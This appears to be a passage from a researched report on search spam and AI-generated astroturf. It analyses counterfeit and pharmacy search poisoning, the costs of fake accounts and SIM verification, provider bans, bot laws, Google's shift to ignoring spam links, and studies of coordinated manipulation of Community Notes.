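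Orders tended to rise and fall with a campaign's presence in search results. The clearest case was a campaign called KEY, which had 1,980 doorways and 97 shops. In mid-December 2013 most of its pages dropped out of the top 100, and Google labelled half of the remaining ones as hacked. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and the shops later stopped processing them. Google may have caused the drop in rankings, or the campaign may have stopped promoting its pages. Pushing pages out of the top ten was not enough to reduce orders for another campaign, MOONKIS. In March 2014 it had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high.

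**Warning labels.** Google added the words "This site may be hacked" to some results, but people could still click through. Only 2.5 percent of the spam results carried the label, partly because Google usually labelled only a site's home page, while the spammers' pages were deeper in the site. Labelling every spam result on those sites would have added 49 percent more labels, but less than 4 percent of the spam results would have had one. The larger problem was that Google had not flagged most of the hacked sites at all. When it did, the label arrived between 13 and 32 days on average after the doorway first appeared.

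Brand owners can ask a court to hand over a shop's domain. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but these included only 290 (3.9 percent) of the 7,484 shops in the study. Those shops had been in the search results for an average of seven to ten weeks before they were seized. A new domain costs a few dollars and takes minutes to buy. Seizing one can cost 50 to 100 times as much, and the case takes days or weeks to reach a judge.

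When a brand owner seized the domain of one campaign's British Abercrombie shop in February 2014, new orders fell immediately. Within 24 hours, the campaign had pointed its doorways at a new domain, and its other shops in the study carried on as before. Of the 290 seized shops, 187 reappeared under new domains, usually within a week or two, and brand owners seized 81 of those again. A fake Chanel shop moved even before its first domain was seized. In two months it had 93,509 visits and about one order for every 151 of them. At the margins on a $250 handbag, one sale would pay for many new domains.

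Seizing the doorways instead would have been harder, since there were far more of them and many belonged to innocent people whose sites had been hacked. The researchers also bought goods from 16 shops, and all the payments went through three banks, two in China and one in Korea. They saw the banks as another possible place to intervene but did not test this.

### Four years of poisoned drug searches

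The counterfeit goods study lasted eight months, which is too short to show whether spammers recover from a change in the search engine. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) collected Google results for a fixed list of 218 drug searches from April 2010 to September 2013, to find hacked sites that sent visitors to unlicensed pharmacies. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2 percent of the results.

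The share of results that redirected in this way rose from about 30 percent in late 2010 to nearly 60 percent in late 2012. It fell 2.3 percentage points after Google's Panda update of February 2011, but by June it was 15.5 points higher than in April.

Google's next relevant change was to stop telling sites what visitors had searched for. Hacked sites had used this information to redirect only people looking for drugs. Google phased in the change between October 2011 and March 2012, but redirecting results still rose by 9.9 points. Google had announced the change in advance so that honest sites could prepare, which gave the spammers time to prepare too.

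The share began to fall only in early 2013, after Firefox, Safari and Chrome switched to encrypted searches that also hid the search terms. It dropped by about 20 percentage points, although Leontiadis and colleagues do not claim that the browsers caused this. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common as redirects became rarer, so some spammers probably just changed methods.

The median time owners took to clean up a hacked site fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 days in late 2013, but the number of hacked sites grew considerably over the same period. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked sites used for search spam. The network was fairly small and its membership changed little, which they took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

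*Investigating the abuse of search engines to promote illicit online pharmacies* (Virus Bulletin, 2011), by one of the same researchers, reports that 7,000 hacked hosts served only a few hundred pharmacy sites. In the four-year study, a small number of intermediaries, mostly operating from a few hosting networks, also kept handling much of the traffic between hacked sites and pharmacies. Leontiadis and colleagues suggest intervening there.

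### Did nofollow reduce comment spam?

Search engines can also make spam less profitable without taking anything from the spammer. They tried this on comment spam in 2005 with nofollow, a label that stops a link from counting as an endorsement.

Comment spam was still plentiful a year later. In the summer of 2006, Wang, Ma and colleagues took 4,803 spam pages that ranked in the top 50 for some search and found 35,878 pages that linked to them. Many of these were open forums full of spam links. The researchers did not record how many of the links carried the label. Without a comparable count from before 2005, we can't tell from these figures whether comment spam fell.

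Spammers had little reason to stop, because posting a comment with software costs almost nothing. If nine blogs in ten adopted the nofollow label, a program that posted to 10,000 blogs would still gain 1,000 links that counted. Nofollow also has no effect on a spam post that itself ranks in search results because it is on a well-regarded forum. In the drug searches, blog and forum pages with spam posts made up 7.1 percent of results between late 2010 and 2013. Their share fell slightly until late 2012 and then rose again.

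Nofollow probably helped search engines more than blog owners. Links labelled nofollow no longer raised a site's rank, but blog owners still had to delete the spam comments. Spammers who wanted links that improved their rank had to find blogs that didn't use the label or get links in harder ways.

### What was slow to replace

Merchant accounts were the most effective target because replacing one took days or weeks, could cost the seller a large sum held by the bank, and required finding one of the few banks willing to take the risk. Spammers replaced domains in minutes for a few dollars, and they found new sites to hack faster than owners cleaned up the old ones. Ranking changes that ignored a trick altogether, as nofollow did, also remained useful because spammers could not restore the value of labelled links by posting more of them.

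Pressure on banks lasted only as long as the complaints did. From late 2011, a trade association gave brand owners a shared system for reporting counterfeit shops to the card networks, but this did not end the trade. A single supplier of counterfeit luxury goods delivered more than 250,000 orders between July 2013 and March 2014. Wang, Der and colleagues did not measure how many complaints the shops' accounts had drawn.

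The evidence on merchant accounts also stops in 2012, when Bitcoin payments had reportedly failed to keep the software sellers in business. Customers are more used to such payments now. Search spam for illegal goods has continued. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) reports that spammers abused tens of thousands of high-ranking sites to place more than 11 million different promotional texts in search results, advertising drugs, stolen data, counterfeit goods and hacking services, among other things.

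## Can raising its costs stop machine-written astroturf?

Closing merchant accounts hurt search spammers because they depended on their customers' card payments. Much astroturf earns nothing from its readers, so there may be no such payment to block. Organisers' largest expense used to be writers. Now that models write the posts, the main recurring expense is accounts to post from, which cost a few cents each on most platforms. Raising that price would ruin operations with thin margins long before it became a burden for a state or a rich client. The measures that raise the price most are also the hardest on genuine users, especially those who need to stay anonymous.

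### Who pays for an operation

Scammers and commercial spammers take money from the public, and some also collect a share of the platform's advertising revenue. A platform can stop its own payouts, and Schroeder and colleagues recommend that content spread by malicious swarms earn nothing. Sites can also act against merchants who buy fake reviews, because these merchants often sell through the site that displays the reviews. The site can withhold their earnings or close their shops.

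Firms for hire are paid by their clients, and those payments are harder to block. No bank would have had a reason to refuse the $4.2 million that Broadband for America paid for its campaign, because nobody had exposed the campaign yet.

Smaller sellers of likes and comments prefer cryptocurrency. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest in a series of experiments in which NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence buys fake engagement to test the platforms. In autumn 2025 the team paid ten sellers in cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could trace only four of the payments to the sellers' wallets, because the other six passed through companies that pool many customers' money. One wallet, probably belonging to a Russian seller, had received about $265,000 in 26 months. Cryptocurrency suits this trade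 better than it suited pirated software in 2012, because a marketer who buys fake comments every week has to learn to use it only once.

States fund astroturf from their own budgets. Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) cites a press estimate that Russia's Internet Research Agency had a 2014 budget of about $10 million and 600 employees. An agency like that has no customers, so nobody can cut off its income, but governments can interfere with its purchases. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), the US Justice Department has used sanctions and money-laundering laws against foreign bot operations, one case at a time.

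### The cost of an account per day

A simple model covers all three kinds of operation:

cost per account per day = (price of a verified account ÷ days it survives) + (posts per day × cost of writing a post)

Suppose a verified account costs 30 cents, lasts three days and publishes 10 posts a day. The account then costs an average of 10 cents a day. Paying a writer 5 cents a post adds 50 cents, for a total of 60 cents a day. If a model writes the posts instead, the total stays at about 10 cents, nearly all of it for accounts.

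The model also shows why removing accounts faster matters more now. If the platform halves an account's life to a day and a half, the organiser using a writer pays 70 cents instead of 60, while the one using a language model pays 20 instead of 10. But the second organiser still pays only a third of what the first paid originally.

Human writers cost more than 5 cents a post. Musser collected press reports of wages at Russian troll farms, from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and of quotas, from 5 to 25 posts an hour. Random draws from those ranges averaged 44 cents a post. A post from the strongest commercial models of early 2023 cost between 0.06 and 0.24 cents, and OpenAI's previous model cost one-thirtieth as much as its newest.

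### What fake accounts sell for

Most platforms send a code to an applicant's phone before opening an account. Dealers with banks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers. Researchers at Cambridge have tracked the dealers' prices daily since 2024 and describe the market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for SMS verification codes in the year to July 2025. A code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The worldwide average was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely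 trivial".

List prices understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with one large dealer and more than 90 percent with another. The difference came mostly from the type of phone number, since platforms have learned to recognise and block virtual numbers. If a dealer does not refund failures, a 21 percent success rate means each working code costs almost five times its list price.

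In the month before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, but showed no such pattern on Facebook or Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an organiser who wants to pass as a local needs a local number, while a Facebook account from any country will do. The rise is consistent with organisers buying accounts for election campaigns, although the prices don't show who bought them.

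Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues provide the model's other input, how long accounts survive. They bought likes, comments and other engagement, identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it, and checked five weeks later how many were gone. The table converts the shares that were gone into an average account lifetime by assuming that a platform removes the same fraction of accounts every day.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Gone after five weeks | Implied average life (days) | Cost per day (euro cents) |
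|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 141 | 0.006 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 857 | 0.008 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 20 | 0.06 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 71 | 0.12 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44 | 0.15 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 44 | 0.26 |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% | 11 | 6.6 |

Astroturf accounts probably don't last this long. The accounts measured had already survived long enough for a dealer to use them, and TikTok's 857 days is an extrapolation from five weeks. The Chinese-language spam accounts on X typically lasted less than two days. Even so, the costs are far below those in the invented example. Keeping 1,000 accounts running would cost about €19 a month on X and almost €2,000 on VKontakte.

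At these prices, generating posts can cost more than the accounts that publish them. Ten posts a day from the best models of 2023 cost between 0.6 and 2.4 US cents, more than the account on every platform except VKontakte. With the cheaper OpenAI model, ten posts cost about 0.08 cents, less than the account on Facebook, YouTube and Bluesky as well as VKontakte. Either way, the total outside VKontakte is at most a few cents a day, while ten human-written posts cost $4.40 at Musser's average.

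The results for X show that how long an account survives matters more than the price of a new one. X accounts were among the cheapest in the experiment, but X was the most expensive platform for a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. Sellers whose accounts don't last long must spread the cost of each one over fewer orders.

An organiser who needs accounts with a history pays far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts on sale, at median prices of $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok. About 30 percent dated from before 2020. Platforms had acted against only 19.7 percent of those the researchers identified as fraudulent. If a $298 Instagram account lasted 141 days, it would cost about $2 a day, tens of thousands of times as much as a blank one.

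That comparison overstates the price of an account's history alone, because the buyer also gets followers and because these are asking prices. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 accounts listed on one marketplace for $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each, but the 1,590 sales there with a published price averaged about $730. An organiser may also be able to resell an account after the campaign, and agents can age new accounts for him if he is willing to wait. Still, a platform that gives little weight to new accounts probably adds more to his costs than one that asks for a phone code.

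### When Twitter blocked the dealers' stock

In 2013, Twitter tried to cut the supply of accounts directly. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues had spent ten months buying 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 dealers, with the company's permission (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013). The median price was 4 cents and hardly changed. Dealers filled 70 percent of orders within a day, often from accounts they had opened weeks earlier and left idle. Twitter's existing defences caught only 8 percent of the idle accounts, because they looked for spamming, which these accounts had not yet done.

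The researchers used the purchases to learn how each dealer's software worked. The software generated names in a pattern, such as "Wendy Hunt" with the username WendyHunt5, skipped steps people usually take after joining, and sometimes completed the sign-up form within a second. The researchers searched a year of registrations for these signs and found several million accounts. Twitter suspended 95 percent of the accounts the 27 dealers had registered, including those they had not yet sold. The owners of only 0.08 percent of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter's staff judged 93 percent of the appeals to be fraudulent.

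The researchers then ordered 14,067 more accounts from the ten dealers with the largest stocks, and 90 percent arrived already suspended. Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, and 54 percent were suspended. List prices did not rise noticeably, but for a buyer who got no replacements, the price of a working account rose from 4 cents to about 40, then fell to about 9.

A one-off purge therefore had much the same effect as a round of complaints about merchant accounts, and the dealers recovered from it faster. The researchers concluded that Twitter would have to catch fake accounts as they registered. Catching them then is harder now, because a model can invent a different plausible name and biography for each account, and an agent can work through the sign-up pages at a person's speed. In Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' experiment, software opened accounts on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram,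 although X and Instagram typically made it solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the software's accounts at once.

### Phone numbers and identity checks

Phone checks raise the price of accounts. In the dealers' adverts that Thomas and colleagues collected, a Facebook account cost 10 cents without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 with it. Asking for a confirmed email address raised the average price of a Twitter account from 3 cents to only 4.7 cents. But the effect of a phone check depends on which numbers the platform accepts. Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014) found in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* that prices for phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent while dealers were using free internet phone numbers. The fall lasted until Google penalised the carriers that dealers abused most.

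A dealer can also use one number for several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much this saves. Let K be the price of a SIM card, m the number of accounts it can verify, and c the costs that every account incurs separately, such as an email address and a solved CAPTCHA. An account with a SIM card to itself costs K + c, while one that shares a card costs

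K/m + c

At the prices in Thomas and colleagues' 2014 study, a phone number costs 14 cents (K), the other costs of an account are 0.57 cents (c), and each number verifies at least 5 accounts (m). Using a number for five accounts instead of one cuts the cost per account from 14.57 cents to 3.37, so a platform that assumes one number per account overestimates the dealer's costs by a factor of 4.3. With current Cambridge prices for verification codes, that factor ranges from 1.2 to 4.3.

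Raising the price of verification can therefore fail to raise the dealer's costs. In one of Maleki and colleagues' cases, the dealer uses SIM cards at 42 cents each, while an honest newcomer buys a single code. Adding a cent to the price of a code costs the newcomer a cent and the dealer nothing. (Most honest newcomers already own a phone, so in practice this burden falls on people who don't.) Limiting each number to three accounts works better because it removes the dealer's whole saving without affecting a person with one account. If SIM cards cost only 14 cents, the limit has to be one.

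A strict limit on accounts per phone number would burden families who share a phone and people who keep separate accounts for work and private life. Google has such a limit but doesn't publish it, and its *Verify your account* page advises people who reach it to use a friend's or relative's number. Each platform's limit also applies only to its own accounts. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a dealer can recover the card's price by selling Facebook and Telegram codes and sell codes for the other platforms for almost nothing.

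Governments can also act on SIM cards directly. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to ban SIM farms. In October 2025 police in several countries closed a network that had set up almost 50 million fake accounts, and seized 40,000 active SIM cards, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. Photo ID rules like those in Japan and Australia seem to raise prices more, but they also end anonymous phone ownership. They do little to protect Japanese Facebook users from fake accounts with British numbers.

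If the regulator had required a separate American phone number for each comment, Broadband for America would have needed 8.5 million numbers for its fake comments. At 26 cents each, they would have raised its bill by about $2.2 million, or half. If each number could have confirmed five comments, the increase would have been about $440,000. Neither check would have shown that the phone belonged to the person named on the comment.

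### Fees and proof of personhood

A platform can also charge for accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees to deter botnets, but report no trial of one. In the cost model, a fee of $1 a month adds about 3 cents per account per day, more than 40 times what an account on X costs now. If the platform charges in advance, the daily cost is higher for short-lived accounts, reaching 56 cents for one that lasts 1.8 days. Spammers with tens of thousands of such accounts would probably give up. But a lobbying client could run 1,000 accounts for $1,000 a month plus replacements, which is little compared with $4.2 million.

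Genuine users would pay the same fee and get nothing new, and people without a bank card might not be able to pay. Payment also links an account to a name, so a dissident loses some protection even if the platform never publishes the name.

Proof of personhood aims to limit each person to one account without revealing who they are. An issuer first makes sure that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, for example by checking a passport or scanning an iris. Maleki and colleagues also mention "pseudonym parties", events held at the same time so that nobody can attend two, where each person collects one token. The issuer then gives the person a signed digital credential. When they join a platform, cryptography lets them prove that they hold a valid credential without showing which one. It also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that platform and different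 everywhere else. The platform can refuse a second account with the same code, but it can't work out the person's name.

An organiser would then need a living person for every account, and a new person each time an account is banned. An account would cost whatever people charge to lend their credentials, and nobody knows how much that would be. If they charged $10 and the account lasted 20 days, it would cost 50 cents a day, hundreds of times the present cost on X. At that rate, a network of 1,000 accounts would still cost only $15,000 a month, which a state or an industry group can easily afford. Cyborg propaganda would cost no more than it does now, because it uses real people posting from their own accounts.

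Schroeder and colleagues say proof of humanity is "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. They propose letting verified people post anonymously and rechecking them from time to time to limit hijacking. Repeated checks would also force an organiser to go back to everyone who had lent him a credential, and some would refuse or ask for more money.

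False positives would also do more harm. Someone banned by mistake today can usually open another account, but under a one-person rule they would lose access to the platform altogether. The system would therefore need a far better appeals process than platforms now offer.

### Bans by AI providers

Providers of closed models can ban customers who use them for astroturf. In June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review, OpenAI disclosed that it had disrupted a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts about tariffs, AI policy and data centres for American readers.

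Musser's calculations show how little such a ban costs an organiser who has somewhere else to go. They assume that a person reviews the model's drafts before posting them, which is cheaper than writing when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC the cost of running the model for one draft, and p the share of drafts that are good enough to use. If a post written by hand costs 44 cents (w/L), α is 5 and IC is 1 cent, then a machine-drafted post costs about 13 cents when three drafts in four are usable, a saving of 70 percent. When only one in four is usable, it costs 39 cents, which saves little.

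Suppose the ban forces the organiser onto a worse model that anyone can download, and only half its drafts are usable. Each post would then cost him about 20 cents instead of 13, still less than half the price of writing it by hand. Musser concludes that monitoring by providers adds very little to an organiser's costs once open models are available. The groups in the New York Times investigation were already using open models.

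An organiser who lets agents post without review pays no wages, only the cost of running the model. Musser assumed that running one's own copy might cost up to ten times as much as buying text from a provider, or at most 2.4 cents a post. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that, once set up, ran with nobody involved. It used a model to write posts, a second service to make pictures and videos, and a third to publish the results across the platforms.

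Bans are more useful as a source of evidence than as a way to raise costs, because an AI provider can see instructions and drafts that platforms do not. But the provider has to examine what its customers write to find that evidence. A volunteer who drafts fifty versions of a letter for an open campaign would look much like an astroturf contractor, and the provider would have to tell them apart without knowing how either will use the text.

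### Laws on bots and fake reviews

Several American states require operators of automated accounts to disclose the automation. California's law, in force since 2019, covers bots that deceive people about being artificial to sell something or influence an election vote. It would not cover a bot that comments on a federal regulation, or an account whose posts a person approves one by one. The Regulatory Review adds that disclosure rules written for crude spam bots offer limited protection against systems that evade detection, since authorities must find an undisclosed bot before they can punish anyone.

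The First Amendment also limits such rules in the United States, because it protects anonymous political speech, and courts have been sceptical of disclosure requirements that discourage it. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which could include the bot laws. The European Union requires labels on AI-generated content and makes large platforms assess the risk of manipulation every year. The platform assessments are probably more useful than the labels, because they do not depend on the organiser's honesty.

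Laws against fake reviews are easier to enforce than laws against political astroturf. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including AI-written ones. It also bans selling fake followers and views to buyers who use them to exaggerate their commercial importance. An investigator can check whether a reviewer bought the product, and the company that gains from the review has an address and assets. Political opinions leave no purchase record, and a client abroad may have no assets that a court can seize.

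## What should a platform do with a suspicion it cannot prove?

Higher costs and new laws won't stop all astroturf, and a platform that looks for the rest will mostly end up with suspicions it cannot prove. It may find 300 accounts that reword the same message and share a few network addresses, which could be the work of a contractor or a student union. Google faced similar doubts about links. In 2012 it began punishing sites that seemed to rely on manipulated links, and by 2016 it had mostly switched to ignoring the links. Social networks can likewise ignore suspect likes and follows. Ignoring suspect replies and posts is harder because people read them directly.

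### Four responses

A platform can remove a suspect account, label it, demote it or discount it. Demoting lowers the ranking of the account's own posts. Discounting stops the account's likes, follows and reposts from raising anyone else's ranking, without punishing anyone.

| Response | What the organiser learns | What a wrongly flagged person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Which accounts the platform caught | Account, followers and past posts |
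| Label | The same, and the public learns it too | Credibility with readers |
| Demote | That views have fallen, if he compares accounts | Much of their audience, often without notice |
| Discount | Very little, unless he runs tests | The small weight of their likes and follows |

The organiser learns the most from removal, because he can compare the accounts that survived with those removed. Labels work only if the platform applies them to most suspected accounts, and Google put its "hacked" label on 2.5 percent of the search results that led to counterfeit shops. Harm to genuine users matters most when astroturf is rare, because most flagged accounts are then genuine.

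Unlike removal, discounting can be partial. If a platform estimates a 60 percent chance that an account is fake, it can count that account's likes at 40 percent of their usual weight.

### How Google stopped punishing links

Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (24 April 2012) announced the update later known as Penguin. The update would lower the rankings of sites that Google believed were breaking its guidelines, and would noticeably affect about 3.1 percent of English queries and 5 percent of Polish ones. One example was a site with unusual linking patterns, whose outgoing links were unrelated to the surrounding text. Google kept the signals secret so that spammers could not game them.

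Site owners worried that a competitor could get their site penalised by pointing thousands of spam links at it, as Kumar (2012) explained in *How Google’s ‘Disavow’ Tool Can Help You Deal With Bad Backlinks*. Marketers call this negative SEO. Google used to tell owners on its help page that there was "almost nothing a competitor can do to harm your ranking". Schwartz reports in *Google’s New Stance On Negative SEO* that Google changed this around mid-March 2012 to say that it "works hard to prevent" such harm. The change came some weeks before the Penguin update, so it was not a response to complaints about Penguin.

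In October 2012 Google released a tool that let site owners disavow links, or ask Google to ignore them. According to Search Engine Journal, Google was reluctant to provide it but did so because so many publishers were asking. Google told owners the tool was mainly for cleaning up after their own bad link-building. These accounts show that the fear of sabotage by rivals was widespread, but not how many sites rivals actually brought down.

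Sites were also slow to recover from Penguin. Google refreshed its list of affected sites only from time to time, so an owner who had cleaned up a site had to wait for the next refresh. The last refresh before September 2016 had begun almost two years earlier.

That month Google moved Penguin into its main ranking system, where it ran continuously. Illyes (2016), who worked on Google's search ranking team, explained in *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi*, the Vietnamese edition of the announcement, that Penguin now "devalues spam" instead of affecting the ranking of the whole site. In a Facebook comment quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, he said that earlier webspam algorithms had demoted whole sites, while this one managed to devalue the spam. He also looked into a case of suspected sabotage that someone had sent him. Most of the links were on empty profile pages and forum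 profiles, and Penguin was already ignoring them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin looks mostly at your link source, says Google*.

Google's staff can still penalise a site for bought links, a step Google calls a manual action. Google's *Disavow links to your site* advises owners to use the disavow tool only if they have many bad links and those links have led, or probably will lead, to a manual action. So Google's software ignores links that look suspicious, and Google punishes a site for its links mainly after a person has reviewed the case.

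### Why nobody buys bad links for a rival

Suppose a bought link costs c, earns the buyer v if the search engine counts it, and costs him D if the engine catches it and punishes his site. If the engine catches a share q of such links, his expected profit on each one is

(1 − q)v − qD − c

Ignoring bought links deters buyers less than punishing them does. If a link costs $50, earns $200 when it isn't caught, and brings a $150 penalty when it is, a buyer loses an average of $25 per link when the engine catches half of them. If the engine only ignores the links it catches, he makes an average of $50. To make buying unprofitable, the engine has to catch more than 43 percent of the links if it punishes buyers, and more than 75 percent if it doesn't.

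A saboteur who buys spam links to a competitor's site wants the search engine to catch them. If the engine penalizes sites for spam links, he can buy the most blatant ones for a few cents each, and each one costs his competitor $150. If the engine just ignores the spam links it catches, blatant links do nothing, and any links it misses help the competitor.

This supports BadRank's rule of penalizing a page for the links on it, not for the links pointing to it. An engine should ignore bad incoming links unless it has evidence of who paid for them.

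### Ignoring likes, follows and replies

Likes and follows resemble incoming links, because an account can't stop strangers from following it. If a platform punished accounts for having fake followers, their opponents could easily use the rule against them. The platform can instead ignore fake followers when it ranks posts. If several accounts seem to share an owner, it can count them as one, just as an early remedy for link spam counted pages on the same host as one. A genuine fan club would lose some influence this way, but its members could still post.

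Search engine users couldn't see link counts, but like counts appear under every post. If the platform ignores fake likes in its ranking but still displays them, the post still looks popular to readers, and a contractor can send his client the numbers and get paid. If it subtracts them from the display, the organiser can see which likes it has caught. The platform can make this harder by updating the display late and in batches, though the organiser will still learn something.

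Replies are harder to discount because they have their effect by being read. A platform can only discount a suspect's reply by moving it down the page, which for its author is the same as demotion. Someone wrongly flagged may go on posting for months to almost nobody. Ranking changes also do little against posts that an organiser plants for chatbots to find, since a company collecting text may take them without knowing that the platform distrusts them.

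### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, adds context to misleading posts without having to decide which accounts are fake. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses the same core method, and TikTok and Google run similar systems.

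Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that user u is expected to give note n:

expected rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale, which in practice usually runs from political left to right. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness that shared politics can't explain. The software fits these values to all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and X publishes a note if its i_n is above about 0.40.

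An example shows what this does to a bloc of voters. The penalty weights are 0.15 for i_n and 0.03 for f_n, as listed in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In the example, μ is 0.17 and the raters, all of average generosity, belong to two camps at +0.5 and −0.5.

- If both camps rate a note helpful, its i_n is 0.72 and X publishes it.
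- If one camp rates it helpful and the other unhelpful, its i_n is 0.29.
- If only one camp rates it, and everyone in that camp finds it helpful, its i_n is 0.35. It stays below 0.40 however many more raters from that camp join in.

In the last case, the software attributes most of the support to shared politics because the penalty on f_n is lighter. A thousand accounts pushing one side of an argument therefore look like one camp, even if each has a different name, style and phone.

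### How well Community Notes resists coordinated voting

The software is vulnerable because it infers a rater's position from past ratings, which an organiser can choose for the accounts they control. Selvam and colleagues tested this on a copy of X's system, using real ratings up to January 2025, and found that controlled accounts could acquire positions across most of the scale. Fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes scoring below the median past the threshold. The figure was up to 31.6 percent for all notes below the threshold, but zero for notes that raters had clearly rejected. The estimated cost was $30.50 a note, including $30 to keep ten phone-verified accounts for a month.

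These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, so an organiser who reuses his ten accounts to save money becomes easier to spot. In response to the study, X added a check that keeps a note hidden if it scores much worse on ratings X requested from contributors than on all ratings. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if only 1 percent of users could rate a given note, an organiser would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the price to about $3,000. They did not report how often an attack would succeed against the whole system. Four of the seven authors work at xAI, on the X team that runs Community Notes.

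Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When 20 percent of the raters coordinated against notes from one side, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. In polarised populations, 5 percent could be enough to block 90 percent of the target's helpful notes. X's data from June 2025 covered about 1.15 million raters, so 5 percent would be nearly 58,000 accounts, which would cost about $173,000 a month at $3 each. A real organiser would need fewer, since many of those raters are no longer active and his accounts need to rate only the notes he cares about. The simulated attack also left a trace, because the share of the targeted side's notes that were published fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent.

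According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X later tightened its rating thresholds, and since late 2025 a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings. Nobody has proved mathematically what this kind of ranking guarantees, so each change needs new tests.

This caution keeps most notes from appearing and delays the rest. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3 percent of the notes submitted up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who would see the post had seen it. Ranking ordinary posts this way would do more harm, because it would push down sincere partisan opinion along with astroturf. A factual correction can win support from both sides, but "repeal these rules" usually can't, whoever wrote it. The method therefore suits notes, and perhaps the choice of which replies to show first, better than a whole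 feed.

### Where search engines had it easier

Google's crawler collects links from every public site, whoever owns it, so Google could see both the sites in a link farm and the sites they linked to. A social network can see only its own accounts. If an organiser writes posts with one company's model and publishes them on another's platform, each company has only part of the evidence.

Spam also made Google's own product worse, and annoyed searchers could go to a competitor. A social network's incentives are more mixed. Fake accounts can make its audience look larger, and their posts may provoke real people into staying longer, though advertisers object if they find out. The owner may also have a stake in the subject of the posts. Elon Musk, who owns X, has AI businesses that depend on data centres, and in August 2026 X accused foreign accounts of interfering on that subject.

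A search demotion may cost a site's owner a lot of money, but he can still say what he likes on his site. For many people, a social network is where they speak, so the right to appeal matters more there. As with Google's automatic demotions, people can't appeal if they don't know that the platform is ignoring them, and the platform gets no complaints from which to estimate its errors. It could have staff check a random sample of the accounts it discounts. It could also copy Google's disavow tool and let a user who suddenly gains 10,000 suspicious followers ask it to ignore those followers.

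Outsiders can check some of this work if they have data. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to very large platforms since 2023, requires them to give approved researchers access to data for independent audits. No American law does the same, according to The Regulatory Review, and in October 2025 members of Congress had to write to the platforms to ask how common bots were. X does publish the code for Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings. This openness also helps attackers, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that analysing the data costs $20 or less. But it let two university teams find weaknesses, one of which X fixed before the paper came out.

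### The data centre accounts

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200 had posted about AI and energy in ways that X thought could "manipulate a legitimate debate", according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Those 200 accounts claimed that data centres were straining the grid and raising electricity prices, and posted cartoons of data centre operators getting rich. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people saw the posts, or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

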